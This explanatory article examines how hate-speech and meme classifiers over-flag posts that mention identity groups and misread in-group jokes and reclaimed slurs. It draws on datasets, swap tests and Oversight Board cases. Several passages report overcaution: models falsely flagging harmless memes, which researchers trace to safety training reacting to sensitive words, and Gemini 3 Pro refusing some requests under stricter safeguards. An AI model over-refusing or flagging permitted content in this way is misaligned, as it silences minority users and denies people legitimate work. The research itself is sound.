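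This position is hard to apply because members of a community can disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes mixed attitudes within communities towards reclaimed slurs, and Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators disagreed on a third of the comments although they shared a country and a dialect. A platform that defers to "the community" still has to choose which members to ask, and whether to follow local people or the targeted group when the two disagree. For example, Indian annotators as a whole may judge a meme about Indian Muslims quite differently from how Indian Muslims judge it, and the meme may also circulate in Britain.

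The two positions differ more over values than facts. A platform could ask local people what a meme means and judge that meaning under a single policy. This would probably settle disagreements over the Cologne meme and "You made me hate girls", which outsiders lack the knowledge to interpret. It would help much less with the memes about transgender people if Americans and Chinese people understood them equally well but disagreed about whether they were acceptable.

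A platform could also keep the individual votes and send disputed memes to reviewers who know the community. New posts have no votes yet, so a model would have to predict which ones people will dispute. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested this on their comments, but neither soft labels nor separate predictions for each annotator reliably identified the disputed ones.

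## Why do classifiers flag the mere mention of a group?

A classifier may flag the caption "my Muslim neighbour brought soup" if "Muslim" appeared mostly in attacks in its training examples, even though hardly anyone would call the caption an attack on Muslims. Researchers call words that name a group, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "Black", identity terms.

### How a name becomes evidence

Suppose engineers train a simple classifier on 10,000 captions, of which 4,000 are hateful and 6,000 harmless. Two of the words occur as follows:

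| Word | Hateful captions with the word | Harmless captions with the word | Ratio of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 400 (10%) | 60 (1%) | 10 |
| soup | 10 (0.25%) | 60 (1%) | 0.25 |

The classifier starts with the odds that a training caption is hateful, 4,000 to 6,000, or 0.67, and multiplies them by each word's ratio in the last column. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which is how logistic regression combines words. If the other words are equally common in both kinds of caption, "my neighbour brought soup" has odds of 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.17, or a score of 0.14. Adding "Muslim" multiplies the odds by 10, to 1.67, and raises the score to 0.63. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the caption only when it includes "Muslim".

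In the training data, 400 of the 460 captions that contain "Muslim" are hateful, so a classifier that flagged all 460 would be right 87% of the time. It would also score well on a test set collected in the same way. On a platform, most posts that mention Muslims are probably about news, holidays or family. If 300 in every 10,000 such posts were hateful, flagging them all would be right 3% of the time.

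A neural network can do better, because it can learn that "Muslim" is a sign of hate next to "vermin" but not next to "soup". To learn this, it needs many examples of the word used harmlessly. When only 60 of 10,000 captions are such examples, misclassifying them adds very little to the training loss.

The imbalance often comes from how people collect examples. Hate is rare in a random sample, so they search for it. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter did this for a model that detected mildly abusive tweets. One part of the training data was a random sample, weighted by views, in which 2% of the tweets were abusive. The other part consisted of tweets that the existing model scored highly or that users were likely to report. About 30% of these were abusive, and this part supplied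 83% of all the abusive examples. As a result, the training data had too few harmless tweets containing words that also occur in abuse.

Using the existing model to choose examples can also carry its mistakes into the next version. But human annotators judged 89,050 of the tweets chosen this way to be harmless. The old model had probably scored many of these too high, so their labels should have corrected some of its errors.

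Meme datasets can have the same problem. For *SAFE-MEME*, Nandi, Sharma and Chakraborty (2024) searched Google Images for hateful memes with terms such as "Islamophobic Memes" and even "Memes featuring people of diverse ethnic backgrounds", and for harmless ones with terms such as "funny memes" or "trending memes". Annotators then labelled the results, and some of the harmless memes do involve protected groups, but these searches are still likely to put most of the group names and minority faces among the hateful memes. The researchers also built a second dataset that pairs each picture with three captions, one openly hateful, one subtly hateful and one harmless, so a model can't do well on it by using the picture alone.

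### Faces, clothes and flags

A picture can have the same effect as a word. If headscarves appear in 5% of the hateful training memes and 0.5% of the harmless ones, a headscarf multiplies the odds by 10, just as "Muslim" did. A photograph of a woman in a headscarf with the caption "when the exam is on Monday" would then score 0.87, although the caption names no group.

An image encoder gives pictures of women in headscarves similar embeddings, so a classifier can learn to give all of them a higher hate score. This bias is harder to discover than one about words, because an engineer can find every caption that contains "Muslim" in seconds, but finding every headscarf or dark-skinned face takes another model, which makes its own mistakes.

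Some systems turn visual cues into words. *Prompting for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (2023) presents PromptHate, which gives a language model a written description of the meme's picture, with extra tags for the things and kinds of people in it. Its developers suggest it may have flagged one harmless meme because the picture contained a rainbow flag, a symbol of the LGBT community.

### How to measure the bias

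The most direct measure of over-flagging is the false positive rate, calculated separately for each group. In the earlier example, the rate was 40% for harmless memes that named a minority and 4% for other harmless memes, a gap of 36 percentage points.

Yee and colleagues also use a measure that needs no threshold, the probability that a random abusive post without a given word scores higher than a random harmless post with it. A value of 0.7 for "gay" would mean that the harmless post with "gay" gets the higher score in 30% of such pairs. At many thresholds, such a classifier would flag harmless posts about gay people while missing actual abuse.

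A gap in false flags between groups doesn't reveal its cause, because harmless posts about one group may contain more slang or more quoted abuse than harmless posts about another. The swap test removes these differences by changing only the group. An engineer writes a sentence with a blank, fills the blank with one group after another, and compares the results. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) does this with short phrases such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by an identity term. After retraining on examples with swapped groups, the models treated groups more evenly in the harmless phrases but less evenly in the hostile ones, so testers should keep the two kinds of phrase separate.

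Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, express the result of a swap test as an excess error for each group:

$$\text{excess}_g = E_g - \text{average of } E_h \text{ over the other groups } h$$

Here $E_g$ is the share of the sentences that the classifier gets wrong when they name group $g$. Wang and Song calculate it separately for hateful and harmless sentences. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 12 of 100 harmless sentences when they name Muslims, and an average of 5 when they name another group instead. The excess error for Muslims is then 7 percentage points.

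The swap test doesn't work for every sentence, because changing the group can also change the meaning. A joke about fasting during Ramadan makes no sense about disabled people, and a line about staying in the kitchen is a familiar insult to women but odd about men. The test also can't detect a bias that affects all groups equally. If a classifier flagged every sentence that named a group, swapping one group for another would show no difference. To catch this, the tester needs a version that names no group, such as "my neighbour brought soup".

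### What happened with text

Researchers first studied the problem in written comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues described it in 2018 in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. According to a summary by Yee and colleagues, words such as "gay" and "muslim" caused false positives because they occurred more often in abusive comments than in others.

Yee and colleagues then checked Twitter's own model. They compared its decisions with people's labels for the same tweets, and trained a second, simpler model to predict from a tweet's words whether Twitter's model had wrongly flagged it. They chose this method over starting from a list of groups because such lists reflect what auditors already expect to find. Of 6,313 words, they examined the 350 that most strongly predicted a wrongful flag.

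The list of words common in wrongly flagged tweets included "gay", "muslim", "jewish", "trans", "black" and "deaf". It also included "white", "male", "republican", "trump" and "ethiopia", along with many swear words and the word "racist", which people often use to object to abuse. The errors therefore involved far more than the names of minorities. Some of the listed words may simply appear alongside the real trigger. The method also depends on human labels, which the researchers acknowledge are probably biased in places.

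A wrongful flag from this model could stop Twitter from recommending a tweet to people who did not follow its author, though it did not delete the tweet. The researchers tried to repair the model by adding about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets that contained the affected words, since most such tweets are harmless. This narrowed the gap between the best and worst words on the threshold-free measure from 0.317 to 0.264, and the model's overall AUROC hardly changed, from 0.963 to 0.961. But results improved for some words and worsened for others, and the researchers could not find out why.

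Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, tested five classifiers on 333 sentences from HateCheck, a public collection of test sentences for hate speech detectors. They made seven versions of each sentence, one each for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They subtracted the median score of the seven versions from each version's score. If "I hate immigrants" scores 0.7 and the median is 0.6, immigrants get +0.1 for that sentence. They then averaged these differences for each group.

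All five classifiers gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. ToxDect-roberta showed the largest difference, 33.9 percentage points for Black people, although its developers had tried to make it less sensitive to identity words. The larger of two versions of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, showed less bias than the smaller one.

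When a classifier gives higher scores to sentences that mention a group, it flags more harmless sentences but misses fewer hateful ones. On a related set of more natural sentences, Google's Perspective API caught 97% of the hateful sentences about Black people, but 16% of the sentences it flagged about them were harmless. For women, only 2% of the flagged sentences were harmless, but it caught just 62% of the hateful ones.

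Newer language models do much better on this kind of test. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran four of them (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) on 421 HateCheck sentences, swapping the same seven groups into each. The differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared when only the group changed. Wang and Song traced the apparent differences in HateCheck as a whole to reclaimed slurs, which the collection includes only for some groups.

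The test can't show whether naming any group raises the score, because every sentence in it names one. The models' overall results suggest that any such effect is small. On the full HateCheck, each model's accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences, was at least 95.3%. A model could therefore have flagged at most about 9% of the harmless sentences, even if it caught all the hateful ones. However, these are short, simple English sentences, and the models may have trained on some of them, since HateCheck has been public since 2021.

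The remaining bias was in the hateful sentences that the models missed. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. When the models explained these mistakes, they often described the sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual. For example, a model might label "women like you" an insult to one person but "trans people like you" an attack on the group. Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

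Those explanations may not show how the models actually reached their decisions, but the models still missed the hateful content. These misses also show that identity terms can lead a classifier to overlook hate as well as to flag harmless content. An engineer who checks only for false flags would not notice that a classifier misses hate against women more often than hate against other groups.

### False alarms in memes

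The evidence from memes is thinner, and much of it is single examples. In *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, Hee, Lee and Chong (2022) trained VisualBERT on the Hateful Memes dataset and examined its mistakes on 500 memes. The model wrongly flagged a meme captioned "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries".

To see which words had raised the score, the researchers used Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a model's score among the parts of its input. Applied to a caption, it starts from a blank one and moves to the real one in small steps. At each step, it measures how much the score would change if one of the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. It then adds up these effects:

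$$A_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the real caption encoded as numbers, $x'$ is the blank caption, $F$ is the model's score and $A_i$ is the contribution of number $i$. A word's contribution is the sum of the contributions of its numbers. If the blank caption scores 0.2 and the real one 0.9, the method divides the difference of 0.7 among the words.

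Hee and colleagues concluded that VisualBERT was biased against the word "Islamic". The model's attention barely linked the word to regions of the picture, so they suspected that the bias came from the text alone. That is plausible, but "goat" may have mattered too. The same paper describes hateful memes that accuse Muslim men of having sex with goats, so VisualBERT could have learned to associate the two words together with hate. The caption may even belong to a benign confounder of such a meme. A swap test would have helped. If the model also flagged "goat meat is very popular in Caribbean countries", the name of the group would not be the cause.

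In their other example, a word and a picture act together. The meme shows a photograph of a woman with the text "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker". "Dishwasher" and "sandwich" contributed most to the high score, and the model's attention linked both words strongly to the woman. Hee and colleagues infer that the model had learned to flag "dishwasher" next to a picture of a woman because sexist memes use the word as an insult. But the dataset may be wrong to label this meme as not hateful. Many people would say that the joke treats the woman as a kitchen appliance, and if they are right, VisualBERT was right to flag it.

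Hee and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and its two examples can show that a bias is possible but not how common it is. The more recent study by Chowdhury and colleagues has the same limit. In that study, two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, flagged a neutral meme that contained the word "Jewish". LLaVA-7B labelled the text a derogatory statement about a person's religion, and Claude 3 Haiku described it as containing stereotypes, although the meme contained neither. The researchers blame safety training that makes models react to sensitive words.

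The word seems a likely cause, because the models' explanations mentioned religion and little else in the meme relates to it. But a single false flag from LLaVA-7B is weak evidence, because the model made so many mistakes. When its prompt contained no examples, it flagged 38% of the hateful memes and 34% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

Detectors for misogyny react to ordinary words for women. Li, Yi and He (2022), in *AMS_ADRN at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, built two models for the MAMI competition on misogynous memes. One, a transformer that processed words and picture together, flagged "when you ask a really cute girl out and she says yes" and a meme in which a man tells his girlfriend that she is beautiful. The researchers blame words such as "she" and "cute girl". The same model missed misogynous memes whose captions had no such words, including one whose caption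 only counted glasses of tequila.

Their other model, which processed picture and caption separately before combining them, labelled all of these memes correctly. But Li and colleagues had picked the memes to illustrate the first model's weaknesses, so these examples exaggerate the difference between the two models. Over the whole test, the second model was only slightly better, with a macro-F1 of 0.684 compared with 0.658.

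Rizzi, Gasparini and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizing misogynous memes*, searched more systematically for words and image tags that sway such detectors. "Dishwasher" pushed the models towards "misogynous", while "Memeshappen", the name of a website for making memes, pushed them towards "not misogynous". The name has nothing to do with women, but a model can still treat it as evidence if it appears more often in one class of the training data, like "Muslim" in the invented example. Balducci, Rizzi and Fersini, in *Misogynous Memes Recognition*, used such a search to find words and visual elements that unintentionally affect a model's prediction.

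### The same joke about ten groups

In May 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues published a much larger test, FBHM (Functionality Based Hateful Memes), which applies the swap test to memes. They started with about 800 kinds of meme template and chose 500 base memes that they thought would work for many groups. They then made ten versions of each meme, about Muslims, Jews, Black people, White people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people, for a total of 5,000 memes.

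The base memes cover 25 functions, each a way of expressing hate or resembling it. Some depend on the type of picture, and others on altered spelling or coded text, visual metaphor, or irony. Five functions contain only harmless memes that look like hateful ones, including counterspeech, which answers or condemns hate. Two experts independently labelled the 500 base memes and agreed well (kappa = 0.84).

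The researchers set aside 500 memes for adjusting models and tested on the other 4,500, of which 3,000 are hateful and 1,500 harmless. The table shows scores for models given no examples and no extra training. U-CoT+, described earlier, collects written answers to questions about a picture and classifies the meme from those answers. The last two columns are calculated from accuracy and macro-F1.

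| Model | Macro-F1 on Hateful Memes | Macro-F1 on FBHM | Accuracy on FBHM | Hateful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 0.587 | 0.415 | 65.4% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.683 | 0.460 | 54.8% | 71% | 78% |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | 0.649 | 0.468 | 56.7% | 75% | 80% |
| U-CoT+ | 0.734 | 0.484 | 57.8% | 75% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.502 | 58.4% | 74% | 73% |
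| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.700 | 0.524 | 56.6% | 65% | 60% |
| A program that flags everything | | 0.400 | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |

Pixtral had the highest accuracy of the six models, but only because two thirds of the memes are hateful and it flagged nearly every meme. GPT-5-mini did no better than a program that flags three quarters of the memes at random. Qwen3-VL flagged a larger share of the harmless memes than of the hateful ones. Training Qwen3-VL on Hateful Memes raised its macro-F1 on that dataset to 0.741 but left it at 0.455 on FBHM.

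The fall in scores shows that these models could not tell FBHM's hateful memes from its harmless ones, but it does not show why. Bhaskar and colleagues say it proves that models rely on shortcuts, such as biases about the groups in the memes. However, all the memes are about one group or another, so there are no versions without a group for comparison. The harmless memes are also difficult by design, so a model with no bias about groups could still fail because it doesn't understand irony.

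The researchers report each group's macro-F1, which combines false flags and misses. Because each meme comes in ten versions, they could instead have reported how often each model wrongly flags the same harmless joke when it is about Muslims, White people or men. For Qwen3-VL with 32 labelled examples in its prompt, macro-F1 was mostly between 0.40 and 0.50 for every group. Bias against particular minorities can't fully explain these low scores, since they were also low for men and White people. The model may react to any group's name, or it may not understand this kind of joke.

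Some versions also seem to differ in more than the group they mention. In one stereotype about shopping, women buy another tote bag, while in what looks like the matching version, men buy another gaming mouse. These changes make the jokes more natural but the comparison less exact.

The prompt may have added to the confusion because it defines a "not-hateful" meme as "an attack which is not hateful and follows social norms", which doesn't cover a meme praising a group. But the models did much better on Hateful Memes with the same instructions, so the wording can't explain the whole drop in scores.

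### What set off the false alarms?

The best evidence that group names bias classifiers comes from the researchers' analysis of individual mistakes. They used a program to cluster wrongly flagged memes by similarity in pictures and text, then looked for what the memes in each cluster had in common.

One common cluster consisted of harmless memes in odd fonts or mixed capitals, such as one about a group "in full ass Sunday mode". Bhaskar and colleagues think the lettering made the friendly part of the caption hard to read but left the group's name recognisable. Other clusters contained counterspeech, such as memes mocking people who hate a group, and ironic praise, such as a caption saying that a group never disappoints. Bhaskar and colleagues think the models reacted to words like "hate" near a group's name, regardless of what the meme said about the hate. These patterns recurred in Qwen3-VL,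 GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

Three versions of Qwen3-VL were right just 24% to 36% of the time on the five functions that contain only harmless memes of this kind, even with 32 examples in the prompt. The researchers' own repair, which adjusts internal calculations, raised the models' accuracy to between 66% and about 70%. Jin and colleagues had found a similar problem in text. Their classifiers did worst on posts that expressed annoyance, disapproval, sadness or fear, and tended to classify anger about hate as hate.

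But the clusters explain only a small part of the over-flagging. The three that Bhaskar and colleagues describe for GPT-5-mini contain 95 memes, while the model wrongly flagged about 1,100. A cluster can also be less varied than it looks. Each base meme appears in ten versions, so the 39 memes with odd lettering could come from as few as four base memes.

A further experiment complicates the explanation that single words cause false flags. The researchers took 50 harmless memes that a repaired version of Qwen3-VL had flagged and covered parts of each one in turn. If the decision depended on one word, covering that word should have changed it. In 31 of the 50 cases, no single covered part changed the decision. In 2 cases only covering text changed it, in 7 only covering part of the picture did, and in the other 10 covering either could.

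Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that these false positives come from the meme as a whole. The results fit this conclusion, but a group may be both named in the caption and visible in the picture, so covering one leaves the other in place. The experiment also tested the model only after the repair, which may have removed most of the mistakes caused by single words, so it provides little evidence about the original models.

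Some of the harmless memes are hard for people to judge too. The researcher who reviewed the 50 wrongly flagged memes agreed with the "harmless" label for 49 but rated 21 as hard to judge. The same researcher rated only 4 of 50 correctly flagged hateful memes as hard.

The models also missed many hateful memes in FBHM, especially those that expressed the attack through coded text, irony or feigned sympathy. GPT-5-mini missed about a quarter of the hateful memes and flagged nearly three quarters of the harmless ones.

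## Can a classifier tell a minority's own joke from a joke against it?

A classifier that receives only the meme can't tell a minority's own joke from a joke against it, because it gives the same image and caption the same score whoever posts them. Suppose a deaf woman sends her friends a picture of a pitch-dark room with the caption "deaf people when someone turns the lights off". The joke is that nobody can sign in the dark, and all her friends have been through it. A week later, an account that regularly mocks disabled people posts the same meme, and its followers laugh at deaf people for seeming helpless.

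When a minority's own joke and a joke against it use the same meme, even a better model can't tell them apart from the picture and caption alone. If people post the meme 1,000 times, 900 times as a joke among deaf people and 100 times to mock them, the classifier can flag every post and be wrong about 900, or flag none and be wrong about 100. A benign confounder differs from its hateful partner in the picture or the caption, but these posts differ only in things outside the meme. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, makes the same point about humour in general. What a meme means often depends on why somebody made it and what the audience already knows.

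### What would separate the two posts?

The most obvious clue is who posted the meme, but a platform rarely knows whether a user is deaf, gay or Muslim. It could guess from the groups people join and the accounts they follow. Guessing sexual orientation or religion would mean keeping a list of people who are probably gay or belong to a minority faith, which would be dangerous in countries that punish them. The platform would also guess wrong about people whose behavior isn't typical of their group.

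The platform does know the audience. A post to twelve friends in a private group is more likely to be a shared joke than a public post is, though hostile people have private groups too and anyone can copy a meme out of one. The message posted with the meme may make clear which kind of joke it is ("us at Dana's birthday"), but many memes come without one, and including the message doesn't reliably improve current models' decisions.

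An account's history is useful because it shows what the user has done, so the platform doesn't have to guess who the user is. Suppose a meme about disabled people appears in 100 hostile posts and 900 friendly ones, and that 60 of the hostile posts and 27 of the friendly ones come from accounts that have attacked disabled people before. A platform that flags the meme only when it comes from such an account makes 67 mistakes (27 wrongful flags and 40 misses), compared with 100 if it never flags the meme.

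Checking an account's record works less well if the platform counts its own past removals as attacks, because Deaf users whose jokes it wrongly removed would then have a bad record. If 135 of the friendly posts came from such accounts, wrongful flags would outnumber correct ones by more than two to one.

### PrideMM

PrideMM, the dataset introduced with *MemeCLIP*, contains 5,063 memes, posters and infographics about the LGBTQ+ movement. Its creators collected them by hand from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, and all date from 2020 to 2024. Five Indian university students who were familiar with the movement labelled each image for four things:

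- whether it is hateful
- whether any hate is aimed at an individual, a community, an organisation or nobody in particular
- whether it supports the movement, opposes it or is neutral
- whether its creator meant it to be funny

The last label depends on the creator's intention, so annotators had to mark a cruel joke as humour even if they didn't find it funny. But they had to guess the intention from the image, because PrideMM doesn't record who made or posted a meme. The researchers also removed duplicate images, so if a gay man and a hostile account had both posted the same meme, the dataset would contain it once, with one label.

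Hate and humour often overlap. The annotators marked 2,482 images as hateful and 3,421 as humorous, which adds up to 840 more than the whole dataset, so at least 840 images, over a third of the hateful ones, are both. At least 939 humorous images are not hateful, so a classifier can't use humour as a sign of either hate or innocence.

The "hateful" label in PrideMM covers more than hostility to LGBTQ+ people. The dataset has 1,696 images that oppose the movement, so at least 786 of the hateful ones support it or are neutral. The words most typical of images that attack a community include "gays", "transphobes", "conservatives" and "terfs", a hostile name for feminists who don't accept trans women as women. Many of these images probably mock the movement's opponents. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to flag gay people's jokes about those who attack them, even when the target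 is a political group that the usual research definition of hate doesn't protect.

The MemeCLIP classifier labelled 76% of the test images correctly for hate and 80% for humour, though labelling every image humorous would have been right about 68% of the time. On a sample of 100 test images in July 2024, GPT-4 labelled 70 correctly for hate and MemeCLIP 73. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 tended to flag harmless images, but they don't report how often, and the model is now very old. MemeCLIP also labelled a meme mocking one person as an attack on a community, apparently because its text contained "trans" and "women".

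None of these figures measures how often a model flags a minority's own jokes. Researchers could roughly estimate this from the existing labels by counting how many of the images labelled humorous, supportive and not hateful a model flags. Some of those jokes come from straight allies, but the result would still be more informative than overall accuracy.

### Harmless and harmful jokes

Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, tested models only on jokes, so a model can't do well by telling jokes from serious posts. Their collection includes 3,701 English and 2,304 Arabic memes. Seven volunteers labelled every item as safe or harmful, and the majority decided the final label. They also marked each harmful joke as explicit, if the offence is plain, or implicit, if the viewer has to work it out.

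The table shows results for three of the models. The last column is calculated from the study's other figures.

| Model | Language | Implicit harm caught | Explicit harm caught | Safe memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | English | 50% | 89% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | English | 34% | 81% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | English | 11% | 61% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Arabic | 42% | 47% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arabic | 42% | 69% | 3% |
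| Gemini 3 Pro | Arabic | 23% | 44% | under 1% |

On this test, the models missed far more memes than they over-flagged. GPT-5.2 missed half of the English memes with implicit harm, and Gemini 3 Pro missed nearly nine in ten. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but these may not do better, since Gemini 3 Pro caught less than its predecessor in both languages.

Sharshar and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro often treated harmful jokes as harmless fun. They also blame its errors on stricter safeguards, which made it refuse some requests, but that doesn't fit the results for English memes. The researchers counted a refusal as a verdict of "harmful", so refusals could cause errors only on safe memes, and the model got just 2% of those wrong.

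The low rates of wrongful flags provide little evidence about in-group humour because of how the study defines "safe". In one passage, a joke is harmful if it uses a sensitive theme to demean or target somebody. But under the annotation guideline, a joke is safe only if it has no sexual, violent, racial, religious, historical or disability-related theme that could cause discomfort. A pun about a student who takes Viagra because his professor told him to study hard therefore counts as explicitly harmful, although it attacks nobody.

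The joke about deaf people and the lights could also count as harmful because of its subject, whoever tells it. A model that correctly recognised it as friendly would then lose a point for missing harm, while one that flagged it would gain a point. The safe memes are mostly jokes about other things, so a model can leave nearly all of them unflagged and still flag many jokes that minorities make about themselves.

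### Evidence from text

PrideMM and *Harm or Humor* contain memes but no information about who posted them. The studies that take the speaker into account use written posts, so applying their findings to memes is an inference.

*The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness* describes how drag queens trade friendly insults backstage, a practice they call "reading". An outsider could take the remarks for real abuse, but the performers value them as a way of "building a thick skin" for a hostile world. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) argue that software for measuring the "toxicity" of text can penalise LGBTQ people if it ignores this use of rudeness. When Google's Perspective tool scored posts on Twitter, it rated contestants from the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than white nationalists.

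That result makes some sense, because a drag queen swearing cheerfully at her friends may well be ruder than a white nationalist. But a platform does harm when it uses a rudeness score to decide what is hateful.

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) directly tested how much the speaker's identity matters. They took 109 tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles and replaced the slur in each with eight different ones in turn. One tweet says that not all members of a group can code and "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" shows that the author belongs to the group. Six transgender and non-binary annotators shared the work of judging each post twice, once as if a member of the group named by the slur had written it and once as if an outsider had.

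The annotators called 15.5% of the posts harmful if a member of the group had written them and 82.4% if an outsider had. The study's definition of harm accounts for part of this gap. It counts most offences, including negative stereotyping and using a slur as an insult, as harmful only when an outsider commits them. Annotators who followed it would have produced a large gap whatever their own views.

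The researchers then asked language models to judge the posts. These results for Meta's LLaMA 2 are for posts by members of the group, and the middle column is estimated from the precision and recall that the study reports:

| What the model was given | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| The post alone | about 71% | 10% |
| The post and the fact that a member wrote it | about 77% | 8% |
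| The same, with four worked examples | about 22% | 22% |

Telling LLaMA 2 that a member of the minority had written the post made a useful difference only when the prompt also included examples of how to use that fact. With the examples, the model wrongly flagged far fewer posts but missed about twice as many harmful ones. Even if a platform could find out who its speakers were, it would still have to teach its classifier how to use that information.

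Dorn and colleagues conclude that models do worst on posts that clearly come from a group member, because F1 scores were lowest there. But F1 is a poor guide here, because the recall figures imply that only about 15 of those 464 posts were harmful, and such a small share lowers precision and F1. The same figures imply that LLaMA 2, given only the text, wrongly flagged about 45% of the harmless posts in this set. That rate is very high, but lower than its 71% for all posts judged to be a member's.

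These rates overstate what would happen with ordinary posts, because the researchers picked tweets that another toxicity classifier had already scored as highly toxic. The models are also old, but the problem isn't entirely gone in newer ones. In their 2026 tests, Wang and Song traced differences between groups to reclaimed slurs.

It is unclear how far this applies to memes. A picture can supply the missing context, for example by showing the speaker, or it can make the meme harder to understand. GPT-5.2 detected 88% of the implicit harm in Sharshar and colleagues' written English jokes but only 50% in their English memes, although the two sets contain different jokes. The Hateful Memes dataset can't be used to test how classifiers handle reclaimed slurs because it contains no slurs.

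### Posts that Meta removed

Meta's moderators can read the message posted with a picture, and the company's rules allow satire, reclaimed slurs and quoting hate to condemn it. The moderators still make the mistakes you would expect from a classifier that receives only the meme. Most of the rulings below concern other kinds of post, but one is about a classic meme.

The two-button meme shows a sweating cartoon figure who can't decide which of two red buttons to press. In December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States put a Turkish flag over the figure's face and labelled the buttons "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". Two human moderators agreed that the post broke the rules but disagreed about which rule, and Facebook removed it. The company later decided that it broke the hate speech rule, arguing that the figure could be either condemning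 or embracing the two statements.

In its *“Two buttons” meme* decision, the Oversight Board ordered Facebook to restore the meme. The majority said people use this format to expose contradictions, here between denying a genocide and justifying it. They didn't need to know whether the user was Armenian, because the format and some knowledge of Turkish politics were enough to read the meme this way. A minority thought the user's intention was unclear. A model with the same knowledge could reach the majority's reading too, so this case is easier than the joke about deaf people, where nothing in the meme shows whether the joke is their own or against them.

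In August 2021 an Indigenous artist in North America posted a photograph of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells. The belt was about the unmarked graves found at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Canada, and its title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quotes the slogan of the people who built such schools. According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision, no user had reported the post. The system sent it to a human reviewer because one classifier scored it as possible hate speech, with low confidence, and another predicted that it would spread widely.

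The reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal, even though the artist had written in the post that its "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story". Meta called the removal a mistake and restored the post after the Board chose the case. Both human reviewers had made the wrong decision on a post for which the classifier's low confidence was justified.

*Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerned an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture that had posted pictures of words used against effeminate men. The caption explained that the aim was to take away the words' power. Five moderators fluent in Arabic reviewed the post in turn. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it after an appeal, the fourth removed it again and the fifth confirmed the removal. Meta restored it only because an employee happened to notice and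 asked for another review.

The account's owner said that homophobic users often reported its posts in large numbers. Each new report can lead to another review and another chance of wrongful removal. The post in this case had survived one appeal before somebody reported it again.

Meta has continued to mistakenly remove posts that use reclaimed slurs. In 2024 Instagram removed a drag performer's video because the caption proudly described the performer with a variant of an anti-gay slur. The user told the Board that the post helped bring in bookings, according to *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025). *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) reports that Meta removed one picture from a set of nine about older lesbian couples in Brazil. The reclaimed word that led to the removal was on two of the other pictures.

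In June 2026 the Board published five more cases as *Slurs in Positive Context*. The posts came from Greece, Germany, Ecuador, the United States and India, and only one was in English. A Hindi video about a nineteenth-century revolutionary used a caste name that Dalits, people at the bottom of the caste system, have reclaimed from its use as an insult. In another post, a Turkish speaker in Berlin used a slur about himself and joked about shocking other Turks. Meta admitted that all five removals were mistakes, but only after the Board raised the cases. Neither the Board nor Meta, in its statement on the cases, specified whether a person or a machine made the original decisions.

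Meta's own data could show how common such mistakes are, which hand-picked cases can't. In 2024 the Board asked for accuracy figures that the public could compare across languages, but Meta hadn't published them by June 2026.

### Why not simply trust the joker?

Hostile users also claim to be joking. In September 2020 an Instagram user posted a meme in which Squidward, a character from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, presented false claims about the Holocaust as facts. Users reported it six times, according to Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech*, and Meta automatically rejected an appeal. The Oversight Board later overturned Meta's decision to leave the meme up. A system that treated ambiguous cartoon memes as jokes would make this mistake more often.

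Facebook dropped its general exception for humour after a civil rights audit in 2020 and told the Board that it couldn't define "funny" in a way that worked for moderation at its scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire that criticises people, behaviour or opinions, and agreed to publish it after the "Two buttons" ruling, as Gizmodo reported in *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content*. The deaf woman's joke wouldn't qualify because it doesn't criticise anybody. She would have to rely on the separate exception for people who talk about themselves, and her intention would have to be clear to a stranger.

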